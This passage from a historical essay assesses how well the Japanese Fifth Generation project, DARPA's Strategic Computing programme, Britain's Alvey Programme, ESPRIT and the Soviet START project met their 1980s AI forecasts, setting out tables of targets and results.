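Bibel refused to score the project against the 1981 report because he thought a checklist was rather meaningless for basic research on this scale. He felt that the project had reached all its core targets and had dropped some less central ones for good reasons. He may be right about research, but anyone judging the forecast needs the checklist, because it records what the committee hoped for before anyone knew which parts would work.

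| 1981 target | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million to 1 billion LIPS | Met, at the low end | 150 million according to Feigenbaum, 200 million for PIM/m according to Ueda |
| Prototype with about 1,000 processors | Missed | PIM/p had 512. In *Achievements of the FGCS Project*, ICOT counts about 1,000 "in total" |
| Personal machine of at most 1 million LIPS | Met, but the target was only a ceiling | The PSI-II reached 330,000 to 400,000 |
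| Finished in ten years | Nearly met | MITI added an eleventh year |
| Knowledge base machine with 20,000 rules and 100 gigabytes | Apparently dropped as a separate machine | Bibel describes Kappa, a database program that ran on the inference machines |
| Translation with 100,000 words and 90% accuracy | Dropped | Fuchi said in 1987 that the project did not directly include it |
| Answering questions with 5,000 words and 10,000 rules | Not shown | Furukawa mentions a language system, DUALS, but gives no such figures |
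| Typing from speech, recognising speakers, finding pictures | Apparently dropped | None is among the applications that Furukawa lists |
| Go at amateur grade 1 | Missed | No program in the world played at that level in 1992 |
| Writing programs from a plain description | Missed | Bibel saw ICOT's work on program synthesis as only beginning |
| Intelligence that would "approach that of a human being" | Missed | Feigenbaum found only demonstration programs |

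The project did well on hardware and badly on almost everything that required knowledge of the world, roughly as McCarthy had expected in 1983.

The table is also evidence against the committee's original view that slow inference did the most harm to AI. ICOT's fastest machine was at least 2,500 times as fast as the computers the committee had in mind in 1981, but the expected capabilities did not follow, so speed was probably not the main obstacle. The evidence would be stronger if programmers had had more time to develop the applications. Bibel estimated that they wrote most of the KL1 software in about two and a half years.

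### Who wrote the 1992 evaluations

Most of the detailed praise for the project comes from evaluations that ICOT commissioned for a workshop in Tokyo on 3 June 1992. According to ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992), Fuchi chaired the closed meeting, which was partly meant to thank overseas scientists for ten years of cooperation and encouragement. Uchida and Fuchi write in their *Preface* that they asked foreign researchers who had collaborated with the project to evaluate it. The speakers included Shapiro and Warren, whose ideas ICOT had used. Officials from MITI and members of its evaluation group attended.

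Shapiro compared the meeting to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against two MITI officials. He described a "Logic Programming Mafia" whose members stood up one after another to praise the project and ask for ICOT to be extended. He belonged to that group, and he allowed that its opinions might still be sensible. Bibel called the project "an outstanding success" but acknowledged that readers might consider him biased.

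These witnesses' criticisms are worth more than their praise. Bibel put the economic impact at "probably close to zero", though he expected it to grow in the long run. Shapiro said that he and other believers had hoped logic programming would be proved superior beyond doubt within ten years, and that it had not been. By his account, most of the speakers thought the hardware mattered less in the long term than the software, and some called the heavy spending on hardware a mistake. Shapiro, Bibel and Evan Tick, an American computer scientist who had worked at ICOT, did not blame any of this on a shortage of money, although the 1981 plan had left room for that excuse.

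Bibel also wrote that the 1981 report included its vision of knowledge engineering "for political reasons", and that the public had mistaken this vision for the project's final targets. If so, the mistake was natural, because the vision appeared in an official report and a reader in 1981 had no way of knowing which parts the committee meant as targets and which it had included to win support.

### Was it a failure?

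As a source of products, the project failed. Its defenders mostly argue that it did other things well.

Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, thought observers had overlooked ICOT's training of a generation of computer scientists. ICOT brought together engineers from competing companies, connected them with universities and foreign researchers, and pushed them to publish. It produced an unusually high share of PhDs for a Japanese research organisation, and several of its people became professors. Tick worked there in 1987 and 1988 and saw much of this himself, but he called his opinions unsubstantiated. He wondered whether each generation would need a national project on this scale to build such networks. He added that companies could presumably have gained the same experience in microprocessor design from a more conventional machine.

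ICOT gave its software away, a notable step for a national industrial project. However, most of the programs depended on PIMOS, which limited the release's usefulness. ICOT's *NOTICES FOR IFS KL1 PROGRAM EXECUTION ON KLIC* warned that the large programs would be fairly difficult to move to ordinary computers.

The project's ideas had more influence. Ueda traces several later lines of work to the languages of this period, including a general theory of processes that communicate through shared constraints, and X10, an IBM language for high-performance computing. Ian Foster of Argonne National Laboratory wrote to him that Swift, a language Foster's group still worked on, was the same kind of programming "in another guise". This legacy is mostly in parallel programming, whereas the committee had promised machines that could understand people.

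Colin Garvey's *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018) points out that insiders wrote most of the history of AI, usually from a narrowly American perspective. His *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race* (2020) argues that Japan's announcement of the Fifth Generation project set off a global arms race in AI that lasted more than a decade. Americans who had described the research project as an economic threat later judged it by whether the threat came true. Bibel noticed the same thing in 1992, when people who had spoken of technological war were calling the project a failure because their fears had not materialised.

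This is a good reason not to fault the project for failing to dominate the computer industry. It doesn't apply to the targets for translation, Go or human-like intelligence, because JIPDEC set those itself.

The project has had a strong reputation as a failure. Ueda quotes an email from a computer scientist, born in 1981, who grew up assuming that it was a huge failure and changed his mind after hearing one of Ueda's talks. Ueda doubts that anyone can give a single verdict, because a large project has academic, economic, social and human results that do not add up to one score, and it can hardly be compared with alternatives that nobody ran. He thinks it is too early to judge the project's concepts even 25 years later.

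His point weakens the arguments of the project's admirers as much as those of its critics. Nobody knows what the same researchers would have done with 54 billion yen and ordinary microprocessors, so nobody can say how much of the training or the work on concurrency Japan would have got without the project. The forecast is easier to judge than the project, because judging it only requires comparing the 1981 targets with the results.

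## The American Strategic Computing programme, 1983 to 1993

Two years after Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the American military, began a larger programme called Strategic Computing. DARPA had been the main supporter of American AI in the 1960s and 1970s. The Strategic Computing plan had a more detailed timetable than Japan's and specified what the machines would do, by which year and for which branch of the armed forces, so it is easier to check against what happened.

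### The 1983 plan

DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) opens its military case with a radar that failed in a recent war. The radar was supposed to track aircraft through any manoeuvre. The enemy, who owned the same model, flew in groups of four that split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar kept pointing at the middle of the group until it had lost all four. The fix was logically simple, but nobody in the field could make it. Programmers at home had to rewrite the software and send it out by air, which took several days.

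DARPA's answer was the expert system. An expert system keeps its rules in a separate knowledge base, so someone could in principle add a rule about splitting formations without changing anything else. DARPA also promised that these systems would explain their decisions, unlike conventional programs, which it described as "black boxes".

The radar story also shows a limit of this answer. A new rule helps only after someone has understood the new tactic, but DARPA wanted machines that could cope with tactics nobody had foreseen.

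DARPA drew the programme as a pyramid. Shared services such as networks and chip-making facilities were at the bottom. Microelectronics came next, then parallel computers, then four "intelligent functions": vision, speech, natural language and expert systems. Three applications were near the top: a driverless land vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

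The four functions had these targets. The years are American fiscal years, which begin the previous October.

| Function | Targets |
|---|---|
| Vision | 1986: recognise simple terrain and crude objects. 1988: match landmarks to a map in simple terrain. 1990: recognise landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain. 1992: carry out reconnaissance in changing surroundings |
| Speech | 1986: 100 words from a known speaker in severe noise. 1988: sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary, adapting to the speaker, in low noise. 1989: 200 words from any speaker in severe noise. 1992: sentences from a 10,000-word vocabulary, from any speaker, in moderate noise |
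| Natural language | 1986: commands and questions to a database. 1988: paragraph-length intelligence reports on air threats. 1990: conversation about a planning task. 1993: explanation and planning support for several users, drawing on streams of text |
| Expert systems | By 1993: 30,000 rules, applied at 12,000 a second, in simulations running up to five times faster than real time |

The land vehicle alone needed about 6,500 rules and had to apply 7,000 a second. Existing expert systems averaged 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. Applying one rule could take tens of thousands of ordinary computer instructions. At 20,000 instructions per rule, the vehicle would need a computer that ran 140 million instructions a second, about four times the speed of the most powerful conventional computers of 1983.

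Vision needed far more computing power. DARPA estimated that the vehicle would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, and elsewhere in the same plan gave a figure of a trillion for the long-range version. One university robot that steered itself along corridors took 15 minutes to analyse the scene after every metre it moved. It would have needed a computer about 1,000 times as fast to keep up a walking pace, and about 15,000 times as fast to travel at the 60 km/h planned for the land vehicle.

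DARPA recognised that the slowest part of building an expert system was getting the knowledge out of the expert, whereas the Japanese committee mostly blamed slow inference. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) reports that the medical program MYCIN took 20 person-years to produce 475 rules. At that rate, 30,000 rules would take about 1,260 person-years. DARPA planned tools that would take in knowledge directly from experts, texts and data, so its target for rules depended on a second forecast, that knowledge acquisition could be automated.

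DARPA also hoped for expert-system "shells" general enough to serve all three applications. A shell is a reasoning program that others can fill with rules about their own subject, and builders had already made one by removing the medical knowledge from MYCIN. Saul Amarel, who later ran DARPA's computing office, thought a "generic expert system" was a contradiction in terms.

### Why everything had to arrive together

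The applications were meant to "pull" the technology along. The land vehicle shows how this would work.

1. To drive on its own, the vehicle needed software that could find roads, landmarks and obstacles.
2. To run that software in time, it needed a parallel computer far faster than any available.
3. To carry the computer, it needed chips that used little space and power. DARPA allowed at most 15 cubic feet and one kilowatt.

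Each step therefore set the requirements for the next, but DARPA scheduled all the work in parallel. If it had waited for the chips before designing the computer, and for the computer before writing the software, the vehicle could not have been ready within ten years.

The weakness was that one late part could delay everything that depended on it. The vehicle's engineers would then have to either miss their demonstration or use equipment they could already buy. Using existing equipment would keep the programme on schedule, but the demonstration would no longer test the new technology.

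Roland and Shiman found that the founders left no management structure to handle this. Managers of the naval project, for example, expected to run simulations on the Butterfly, a parallel computer that DARPA was not due to evaluate until 1986. According to a July 1983 draft of the plan, success depended on "technological breakthroughs", which nobody can schedule. Research with results predictable enough to schedule would probably not have been very ambitious.

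The dates came from specialists. Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, had asked them to predict where their fields could be in five or ten years "with appropriate funding", in Roland and Shiman's words, and to be ambitious but realistic. Most belonged to the research community that DARPA already supported. They knew their fields best, but they also stood to receive the funding, so their estimates were probably optimistic.

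Kahn, who had helped design the protocols that became the basis of the internet, wanted to strengthen research on chips, parallel machines and AI without promising particular products. He compared research to the expedition of Lewis and Clark, who could not have described the American West before they crossed it. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, replied in effect that Congress would not fund research without a specific goal.

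### How DARPA won the money

Kahn's first draft, in September 1982, justified the programme by competition with Japan and called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". By May 1983 the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the main threat in the plan, but Japan remained the better argument in Congress. Edward Feigenbaum, whose book had warned of the Fifth Generation, testified there. A senior House Armed Services Committee staffer told Cooper he should spend substantially more than the $50 million he had requested for the first year.

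Cooper and Kahn had visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path. Cooper later said that he nevertheless used the Japanese threat "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. The funding is therefore poor evidence that DARPA's leaders feared Japan. The American and Japanese programmes are also not independent forecasts, because Kahn's draft cited Japanese interest in general-purpose AI applications as a reason to pursue them.

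Clinton Kelly, an engineer who had been funding unusual machines at DARPA, helped to define all three applications, according to the Good Science Project's history of the programme's military projects. The applications helped to win over the armed services, because few generals would campaign for better chip design but they could see the use of a driverless scout vehicle. They were therefore partly a way to win support, not simply DARPA's best guess about what AI would do first.

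DARPA expected to spend about $600 million on the programme in its first five years. By Roland and Shiman's count, it spent an extra $1 billion on computer research between 1983 and 1993, roughly two and a half times the cost of the Fifth Generation project. In the first year, 72% of the money went to chips, computers and shared services, and only 13% to the AI functions. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history, but the contract ended early and they never got complete access to the agency's records. They insisted on reaching their own conclusions, and their book is much less of an insiders' account than ICOT's evaluations.

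### The objections of 1984

The most organised opposition came from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group formed by people worried about computers and nuclear war. One of its founders, Severo Ornstein, had helped build the first computer networks. In 1984 he wrote an assessment of the programme with Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman, both researchers at Xerox.

The critics began from DARPA's own complaint that ordinary programs fail in battle when something unexpected happens. They argued that AI programs had the same weakness because these too depended on what their builders had anticipated. More rules and faster machines would widen the range of situations a program could handle, but would not enable it to recognise when it had left that range. The critics therefore opposed relying on AI programs for decisions with potentially devastating consequences.

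DARPA's plan offered partial answers. It promised knowledge bases that people could update quickly, systems that explained their advice, and mock combat trials of pilots with and without the pilot's assistant. These would have been reasonable safeguards for a system that advised a human, but they were less useful for a vehicle operating alone behind enemy lines, or when a commander had no time to read an explanation.

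Cooper's argument to Congress was mainly about computing power. He said that existing supercomputers were built for arithmetic and that new ones designed for symbols would finally realise AI's potential. This did not answer Ornstein's point about reliability. When two senators pressed Cooper on whether a missile defence system might have to act before the president could decide, he dismissed the question as hypothetical. Missile defence was a separate programme, but Roland and Shiman report that the exchange confirmed the critics' distrust of him.

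A Pentagon advisory panel endorsed the programme's applications in December 1984, but two of its members, Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, dissented on whether AI was ready. Brooks had led the software work on IBM's System/360 computers, and Everett had worked on the first national air defence system. Everett thought the military needed to understand its problems better before it bought more computing power. Brooks complained that the plan favoured "the glamorous and speculative" over what was doable, and recommended powerful microcomputers, which commercial firms were already improving.

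Brooks's dissent holds up particularly well. He doubted the part of the programme that later disappointed, and he identified microcomputers as a technology that would advance without the programme. Roland and Shiman note that Strategic Computing neither anticipated nor led the rise of microcomputers.

### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

DARPA's example application for the Army was a scout vehicle that could cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 km/h. It would plan a route from a digital map, avoid obstacles, find its position from landmarks, identify targets and report back. The request for bids drew only three proposals, all from industry. The aerospace company Martin Marietta won. It built an eight-wheeled vehicle with a video camera and a laser scanner, and tested the vehicle near Denver.

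The vehicle followed roads by colour. The asphalt on the test track was bluer than the dirt beside it, so one version of the software subtracted the blue part of each picture from the red part, which made the road dark and the dirt bright. The software then traced the edges of the road and passed them to a planning program, which steered the vehicle between them.

In 1985 the vehicle drove about a kilometre at 3 km/h. By 1987 it could follow a road at 20 km/h or more. That year it also used a map and its sensors to cross about 600 metres of rough ground at roughly 3 km/h, which was among the first off-road runs of its kind. This was real progress in two years, but the off-road run covered about an eightieth of the 50 kilometres in the plan, at about a twentieth of the planned maximum speed.

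Lighting and dirt caused much of the trouble. Mud that other vehicles had carried onto the asphalt looked like the shoulder. Low autumn sun glinted off pebbles in the road surface, and shadows and repair patches created false edges. The rule that roads are bluer than dirt was correct on most of the track most of the time. Engineers could add a correction for each exception, but they could not list every combination of exceptions, such as a shadow falling across a muddy patch at sunset.

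Roland and Shiman titled one section of their chapter on the vehicle "The Tyranny of the Demonstration". Regular public tests gave DARPA the visible progress it had promised, but they also rewarded the contractor for completing a familiar track on the day of the test. A system tuned to that track can improve its score without getting much better at driving elsewhere.

DARPA stopped the project in 1988. Carnegie Mellon University had its own robot van, and a small neural network there called ALVINN soon learned to steer from a human driver's example.

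### The Pilot's Associate

The second application was an assistant for a fighter pilot who had too many instruments to watch. It would monitor the aircraft, suggest tactics, revise the mission plan and take spoken commands. Early studies divided the work among five expert systems, which the Good Science Project lists as mission planning, aircraft status, situation assessment, tactics and communication with the pilot.

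Development began in 1986. DARPA awarded $13.2 million to a team led by Lockheed and $8.8 million to one led by McDonnell Aircraft. Each company agreed to pay half the development costs because it hoped for an advantage in bidding for the Air Force's next fighter. Their willingness to pay is therefore only weak evidence that they trusted the technology.

Lockheed demonstrated its system in a cockpit simulator in March 1988. It dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned when the mission changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. It took 180 minutes to process 30 minutes of flight, a sixth of the speed a pilot would need. This was not a serious setback, because much of the software was not running on the fastest machines available, and ordinary chips were improving quickly enough to close a sixfold gap within a few years.

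The Air Force was pleased enough with this demonstration to plan for a version that could fly missions within three years. A second demonstration, in November 1989, added reasoning from imperfect sensor data, and the Air Force moved the project into further development. By about 1991 it was clear that the system would not reach service, although later projects used some of its technology and lessons.

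Both demonstrations took place in simulators. DARPA had said in 1983 that it would measure combat performance with and without the assistant on instrumented flight ranges, but the project ended before those tests. The project showed that five expert systems could work together on a prepared mission. It is unknown whether their rules would have worked against an opponent trying to surprise them, as in the radar story.

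### Battle management and the DART planner

The plan for the naval application was the most ambitious. The system would display the battle area, guess what the enemy intended, propose courses of action and simulate their likely results. It would then explain its ranking of the options to the commander and write the orders for the chosen one. After each phase of the fighting, it would revise its own rules. DARPA estimated that this would take 20,000 rules and 10 billion instructions a second, plus another billion for understanding English.

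The project had a head start because the Navy already had an expert system aboard the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson*. The single battle manager became several narrower programs. One of them, the Force Requirements Expert System (FRESH), kept track of which ships were ready for duty and suggested replacements when one dropped out. The Navy tried it at its Pacific Fleet headquarters in Hawaii, where planners could quickly get answers that had taken hours of staff work. Another program, IRUS, let users question a database in English. It had a vocabulary of about 4,500 words by 1986, according to the Good Science Project, against an eventual target of 15,000.

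These programs were useful, but they were far from being able to infer an enemy admiral's intentions. FRESH had an important advantage over the land vehicle because its information arrived as symbols, in reports that listed ships, faults and locations. The land vehicle first had to turn a camera picture into symbols such as "road" and "rock", and most of its failures occurred at that step.

DARPA's best-known success in AI from this period, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), had the same advantage. The United States used it to schedule military transport for the Gulf War of 1991. The plans covered up to 50,000 vehicles, people and items of cargo at a time, with their starting points, destinations and routes. DART cut the time needed to produce them from weeks to hours.

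DARPA later said that DART had more than repaid its thirty years of investment in AI. Roland and Shiman put the agency's annual AI budget at $14 million before Strategic Computing and $44 million once the new money arrived. If DARPA had spent $14 million a year from 1962 to 1983 and $44 million a year from 1984 to 1991, that investment would total roughly $660 million, ignoring inflation.

Savings on that scale are possible when a country is moving an army across the world, but they can't be confirmed because nobody ran the same deployment without DART for comparison. It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from AI and how much from good database and graphics software. The claim came from the agency that made the investment, so it is best treated as a plausible estimate from an interested party.

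Even if the claim is right, it provides little support for the 1983 forecast, because DART was not one of the three applications. It better supports Kahn's view that research produces benefits that its sponsors cannot predict.

### The turn to high-performance computing

Cooper and Kahn, who founded the programme, both left DARPA in 1985. The programme's budget for that year fell from a planned $95 million to $72 million.

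In November 1987 Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office. He regarded expert systems as little more than clever programming. He thought the agency should wait for a technology that was about to advance quickly and then back it, as a surfer waits for a wave, and he did not believe that AI was the next one. He cut AI funding sharply and favoured parallel computing. Schwartz left in September 1989, but the office did not return to the original plan.

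Parallel computing had produced more for the money. The architecture programme had backed a start-up called Thinking Machines, whose first Connection Machine had 65,536 very simple processors. Scientists could use such computers to model the weather or the flow of air over a wing, whether or not AI succeeded. By the early 1990s, DARPA's managers had adopted the name "high performance computing" and replaced the goal of machine intelligence with "grand challenges" in science and engineering.

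The cuts make the forecast harder to score. A supporter of symbolic AI could argue that DARPA withdrew the money five years before the last targets fell due, so the programme never had the resources the forecast assumed. That is a fair defence of the targets for 1990 and later, but a weaker one for the earlier targets, and disappointing early results were part of the reason for the cuts.

### Scoring the milestones

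Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing had some remarkable technical successes but never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised. DARPA had meant to advance a whole field together and join the parts, but in their view it failed to connect them. Writing in 2002, they thought it too early to judge many of the technologies the programme had supported.

| Forecast | Result | Evidence |
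|---|---|---|
| Speech, 1988: 1,000 words | Met early | By 1987 a Carnegie Mellon system recognised 1,000 words in real time with over 90% accuracy, says the Good Science Project |
| Speech, 1986 and 1989: small vocabularies in severe noise | Unclear | The Pilot's Associate never reached a combat cockpit |
| Speech, 1992: 10,000 words | Nearly met | Research systems handled vocabularies of about this size by late 1992, mostly for sentences read aloud in quiet rooms |
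| Language, 1986: questions to a database | Met | IRUS was ready for naval trials |
| Language, 1988: reports understood, with an eventual 95% accuracy | Missed | In a DARPA test in 1991, the best programs found only about half the required facts in news reports |
| Language, 1990 and 1993: conversation and planning support | Missed | The naval programs did much narrower jobs |
| Vision, 1986: simple terrain | Partly met | The land vehicle followed roads, but shadows and mud misled it |
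| Vision, 1988: landmarks matched to maps | Partly met at best | The vehicle made a short cross-country run with a map in 1987 |
| Vision, 1990 and 1992: complex terrain and reconnaissance | Missed | DARPA stopped the vehicle in 1988 |
| Expert systems: 30,000 rules, five times real time | Not shown | The Pilot's Associate ran at a sixth of real time in 1988 |
| Parallel computers with 1,000 processors | Met | The Connection Machine |
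| Signal processing at a trillion operations a second by about 1990 | Apparently missed | The world's fastest general-purpose computer managed about 60 billion in June 1993 |

The speech row is the most instructive for judging a paradigm forecast. An earlier five-year DARPA speech programme ended in the 1970s without a machine that came close to understanding people in real time, and the agency cancelled the planned follow-on work, so the new target was not easy. The 1983 timetable called for a database and rules for recognising the sounds of speech, but the Carnegie Mellon system that reached the target relied mainly on statistics learned from recordings. DARPA was right about the capability and slightly pessimistic about the date, but it expected written rules to play a much larger part than they did.

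## The British, European and other responses to Japan

Within about three years of the Tokyo conference of October 1981, Britain and the European Community had started their own programmes, and American companies had set up a research consortium called MCC. The Soviet Union followed in 1985. *Project START*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes MCC and the British and European programmes as responses to "Japan's challenge". This is fair for Britain but less accurate for the European programme, which officials in Brussels began planning before Japan announced anything.

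### How Britain decided

In October 1981 Kenneth Baker, the minister for information technology, sent a delegation to Tokyo to look for joint ventures between British and Japanese companies. Ringrose (1994), in *The Bureaucratic Imperative*, used interviews with officials, ministers and industrialists to reconstruct what happened next. The Japanese wanted several British academics for the Fifth Generation project, but not British companies. The delegation came home "deeply shaken", worried about a brain drain and convinced that Britain needed a similar programme.

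Margaret Thatcher's government disliked subsidies to industry, so the officials looked for a form of support that ministers could accept. The state would pay half the cost of research that companies did with each other or with universities. The research had to be "pre-competitive", meaning too early to lead directly to a product. The officials first drafted a £250 million plan for AI and microchips. Industrialists objected that nobody had consulted them, and Baker appointed a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom, with one academic among its members. Alvey had about £100 million in mind until officials suggested tripling it.

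The committee's 1982 report, *A Programme for Advanced Information Technology*, proposed a five-year programme costing £350 million, with about £200 million from public funds and £150 million from industry. Thatcher harshly criticised the plan when her industry secretary presented it. She approved it only after the chairman of GEC, a large electronics company, assured her that industry would pay its share.

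When the government announced the Alvey Programme in April 1983, the minister told Parliament that industry had asked for the committee because it feared foreign competition (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 1983). Ringrose gives civil servants a much larger role. The thesis tests a theory that officials compete for budgets, so Ringrose may have been inclined to find that motive. On either account, the decision was mainly about trade and jurisdiction, and few of the people who made it were judging whether written rules were the best route to machine intelligence.

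### A new name for AI

British researchers had a reason to avoid the term "artificial intelligence", because support for AI research had fallen after a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill. He had assessed the field for the council that funded university science. According to the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee's *AI in the UK* (2018), he thought AI research would probably achieve nothing significant for 25 years, and that nobody would build an intelligent general-purpose system in the twentieth century, if ever.

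According to the same history, Lighthill's view was arguably prescient. He was right about general-purpose systems but too pessimistic about narrow ones, since R1 was configuring real computer orders by 1980.

By 1981 leading British researchers wanted to revive AI research. Luke Georghiou, who helped write the official evaluation of the Alvey Programme, recalls that they coined the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems" (IKBS) to escape the taint of Lighthill's report. They also wanted to avoid the looser label "expert systems".

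The official definition of an intelligent knowledge-based system (IKBS) covered any combination of hardware and software that uses inference to apply knowledge to a task, and it set no level of performance. The three-line program about Tom's aunt would qualify, so researchers could build any number of such systems without coming closer to the machines that JIPDEC had described.

### Where the money went

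Ringrose gives both the committee's plan and the final division of the money.

| Area | Planned, £ million | Planned share | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microchips and chip design | 115 | 33% | 33% |
| Software engineering | 70 | 20% | 16% |
| Demonstration projects | 58 | 16% | 12% |
| Interfaces between people and machines | 44 | 13% | 14% |
| AI (IKBS) | 26 | 7% | 13% |
| Education | 20 | 6% | not listed |
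| Communications | 19 | 5% | 4% |
| Computer architecture (added in 1986) | none | none | 8% |

AI's share nearly doubled because the programme's managers had to spend their budget or lose it, and AI researchers had good proposals ready while the big electronics companies were slow to submit theirs for chip research. The head of the IKBS section told Ringrose that it was much easier to fund "the proposals which were on the table". The increase therefore doesn't show that anyone had become more hopeful about AI.

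Britain copied Japan's idea of a national programme that joined companies, universities and government, along with its interest in knowledge-based systems. The managers of the British programme, Alvey, spread the work across the country instead of setting up a central laboratory as Japan had, partly because academics had to teach and partly because the managers thought companies would find it harder to bring results back from a single site.

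Britain also declined to make logic programming the basis of the whole programme. Lord Flowers, a physicist, told the House of Lords in January 1984 that the Alvey proposals were "a direct response" to Japan's. He complained that the programme neglected declarative languages, which include Prolog, except within IKBS (Hansard, 1984). He thought Britain was ahead of Japan in these languages and would soon lose its lead.

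### What the evaluators found

*Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (Guy, 1991) was the official assessment. Guy wrote it with colleagues at the universities of Sussex and Manchester, who had followed the programme for seven years. The House of Lords Committee's history summarises their findings under the programme's three aims.

Participants believed they had met the first aim, which was technological, because they had backed technologies that were still important in the early 1990s. This is a fairly easy test, since the participants were judging their own work and a technology can stay important without doing what its supporters had hoped. Even so, achievements in IKBS received a lower rating in the evaluation than those in other areas.

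The second aim was to strengthen a weak and fragmented industry, and the evaluators thought the programme had succeeded. More than 5,000 people had taken part, and companies and universities knew each other better, but no significant new research centre had emerged.

The programme failed in its third aim, which was to make British companies more competitive. In 1980 Britain's trade deficit in information technology was £300 million. The programme's directors expected it to reach £1 billion by 1990, but it passed that figure in 1984. A programme that began in 1983 could hardly have caused or prevented this, so the deficit is better evidence of the size of the problem than of the quality of the research. The evaluators objected that pre-competitive research could not fix the problem by itself. Companies changed strategy, had trouble moving ideas from research into production, and were short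 of capital.

Opinions differ on how much AI work reached industry. Arnold (1989) considered the achievements of the IKBS programme "considerable" and thought it had begun to build AI skills in British companies. Ringrose writes that academics dominated the projects and companies did very little of the work. Yet by Ringrose's own figures, companies received £11.8 million of the £20 million of public money for IKBS. Georghiou adds that the academics were particularly critical of their industrial partners, and that few companies were willing or able to use the results.

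The researchers also had problems unrelated to symbolic AI. Skilled staff were scarce throughout. The programme's managers bought British computers in bulk, which its director, Brian Oakley, later called "an expensive mistake". Aaron Sloman, an AI professor at Sussex, complained at the time that unsuitable machines were diverting skilled people from advanced research to low-level programming. Ringrose reports that the IKBS work had been planned to last ten years, and the managers had assumed from early on that a second programme would follow. Ministers saw Alvey as a single five-year effort and refused to continue it. In April 1988 the MP Jeremy Bray told the Commons that this had left "a void" in support for applying new techniques (Hansard, 1988).

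These problems make Alvey's modest results weaker evidence against symbolic AI than they appear, but the missing five years don't show that the method would have worked.

### How the AI promises lapsed

Late in 1983 the government announced studies for several large demonstration projects. Plessey, an electronics company, proposed a word processor controlled entirely by voice. Scicon, a subsidiary of BP, was to study an intelligent alarm system for factories and oil wells, and supporters hoped that this work would lead to a "thinking" computer. These hopes were similar to JIPDEC's. A customer could have tested the word processor by dictating a letter, but no one ever devised a fair test for a "thinking" computer.

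In judging the technology, the official evaluators asked whether Alvey had supported the right "enabling technologies", and a better chip counted towards that as much as a machine that could take dictation. AI received 13% of the money, so the programme could do well overall even if its AI had achieved nothing.

Ringrose thinks the most successful demonstration project was one that produced a common design for networked computers. Georghiou describes another, on mobile information terminals, as an important step towards the mobile phone network that Racal launched in 1985 as Vodafone. That project was still at the study stage in late 1983, so it may have contributed little to a network that opened so soon afterwards. Georghiou also notes that Microsoft was using object-oriented programming, one of Alvey's interests, a quarter of a century later, but programmers elsewhere had invented the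 technique well before 1983.

When aims are this broad, a programme's defenders can nearly always find a useful result. Such results may justify the research spending, but they are a poor test of a paradigm forecast because they can come from any method.

### ESPRIT

The European Strategic Programme for Research and Development in Information Technology (ESPRIT) had the even broader purpose of making the Community's computer and electronics companies competitive with those of Japan and the United States.

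A forecasting group inside the European Commission recommended such a programme in 1980. That year Étienne Davignon, the commissioner for industry, invited the heads of Europe's twelve largest information technology companies to discuss the state of their industry. He suggested that they manufacture together, but they refused because manufacturing was too close to their core business. They were willing to consider joint pre-competitive research. The Commission and the British officials arrived at much the same formula for different political reasons.

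The Community's governments approved a pilot phase in December 1982, with a budget of 11.5 million ECU (the Community's accounting currency), or about £6.5 million. About 70% of the money went to the twelve companies whose staff had helped design the pilot. Ringrose puts the cost of the whole ten-year programme at 4.7 billion ECU. The programme covered microchips, software, office systems, factory automation and "advanced information processing", the Commission's name for work that included AI.

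The Commission revised the programme every year after consulting suppliers and users. The House of Lords Committee's history presents this as a strength, because it kept the research close to what companies needed, and lists applications of the results in fields from medicine to transport. That account relies heavily on the Commission's own publicity. Annual revision also meant that ESPRIT had no fixed AI targets of the kind JIPDEC and DARPA set, which anyone could score ten years later. If a line of AI research disappointed, the Commission could ask for something else the following year.

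### The Soviet Union and China

The Soviet response, START, was much smaller. Krayneva (2023) describes it as a temporary team that the authorities created in 1985 to develop fifth-generation computers in answer to Japan. Marchuk (2011), one of its leaders, recounts its history in *The START Project*. Officials first asked a group of specialists to assess the Japanese threat and propose a Soviet plan. The group paid little attention to Japan's design and recommended computers and software built around the needs of users. Between 200 and 300 people then worked on the plan for three years, mainly in Novosibirsk, Moscow and Tallinn.

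Their best-known machine was Kronos, a 32-bit computer that university students in Novosibirsk had begun designing before START existed. By 1988 the team had a workstation, a four-processor prototype and compilers for conventional languages such as Fortran and Modula-2. It also had some tools for what Marchuk calls "intellectualization", but these fell far short of a national commitment to logic programming. Soviet industry used little of the team's work because the economy was collapsing.

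Marchuk writes that events proved the group right about Japan. That may be true, but the authorities classified the group's report as secret, so its forecast deserves less credit than one that outsiders could read at the time.

China's 863 Programme, a national high-technology plan launched in March 1986, also included research on intelligent computers. Its timing is consistent with a response to Japan, but that alone is weak evidence of copying.

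### One opinion or several?

By the mid-1980s, public bodies in Japan, the United States, Britain and the European Community were all funding knowledge-based AI. Their experts had not reached the same conclusion independently, though an observer might have thought so.

The clearest evidence of copying concerns Alvey and ESPRIT. Derek Roberts of GEC, who helped to design the microchip research in both, told Ringrose that the quickest way to write the Alvey paper was to take the ESPRIT one and remove whatever concerned Siemens of Germany and Thomson of France. He called the two chip programmes "identical". In software, the copying went from Alvey to ESPRIT. Philip Hughes of the software company Logica took the Alvey documents to Brussels while both plans were still in draft. These are memories from about ten years later, and they concern chips and software engineering, so they show how the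 committees worked more than how they chose which AI research to support.

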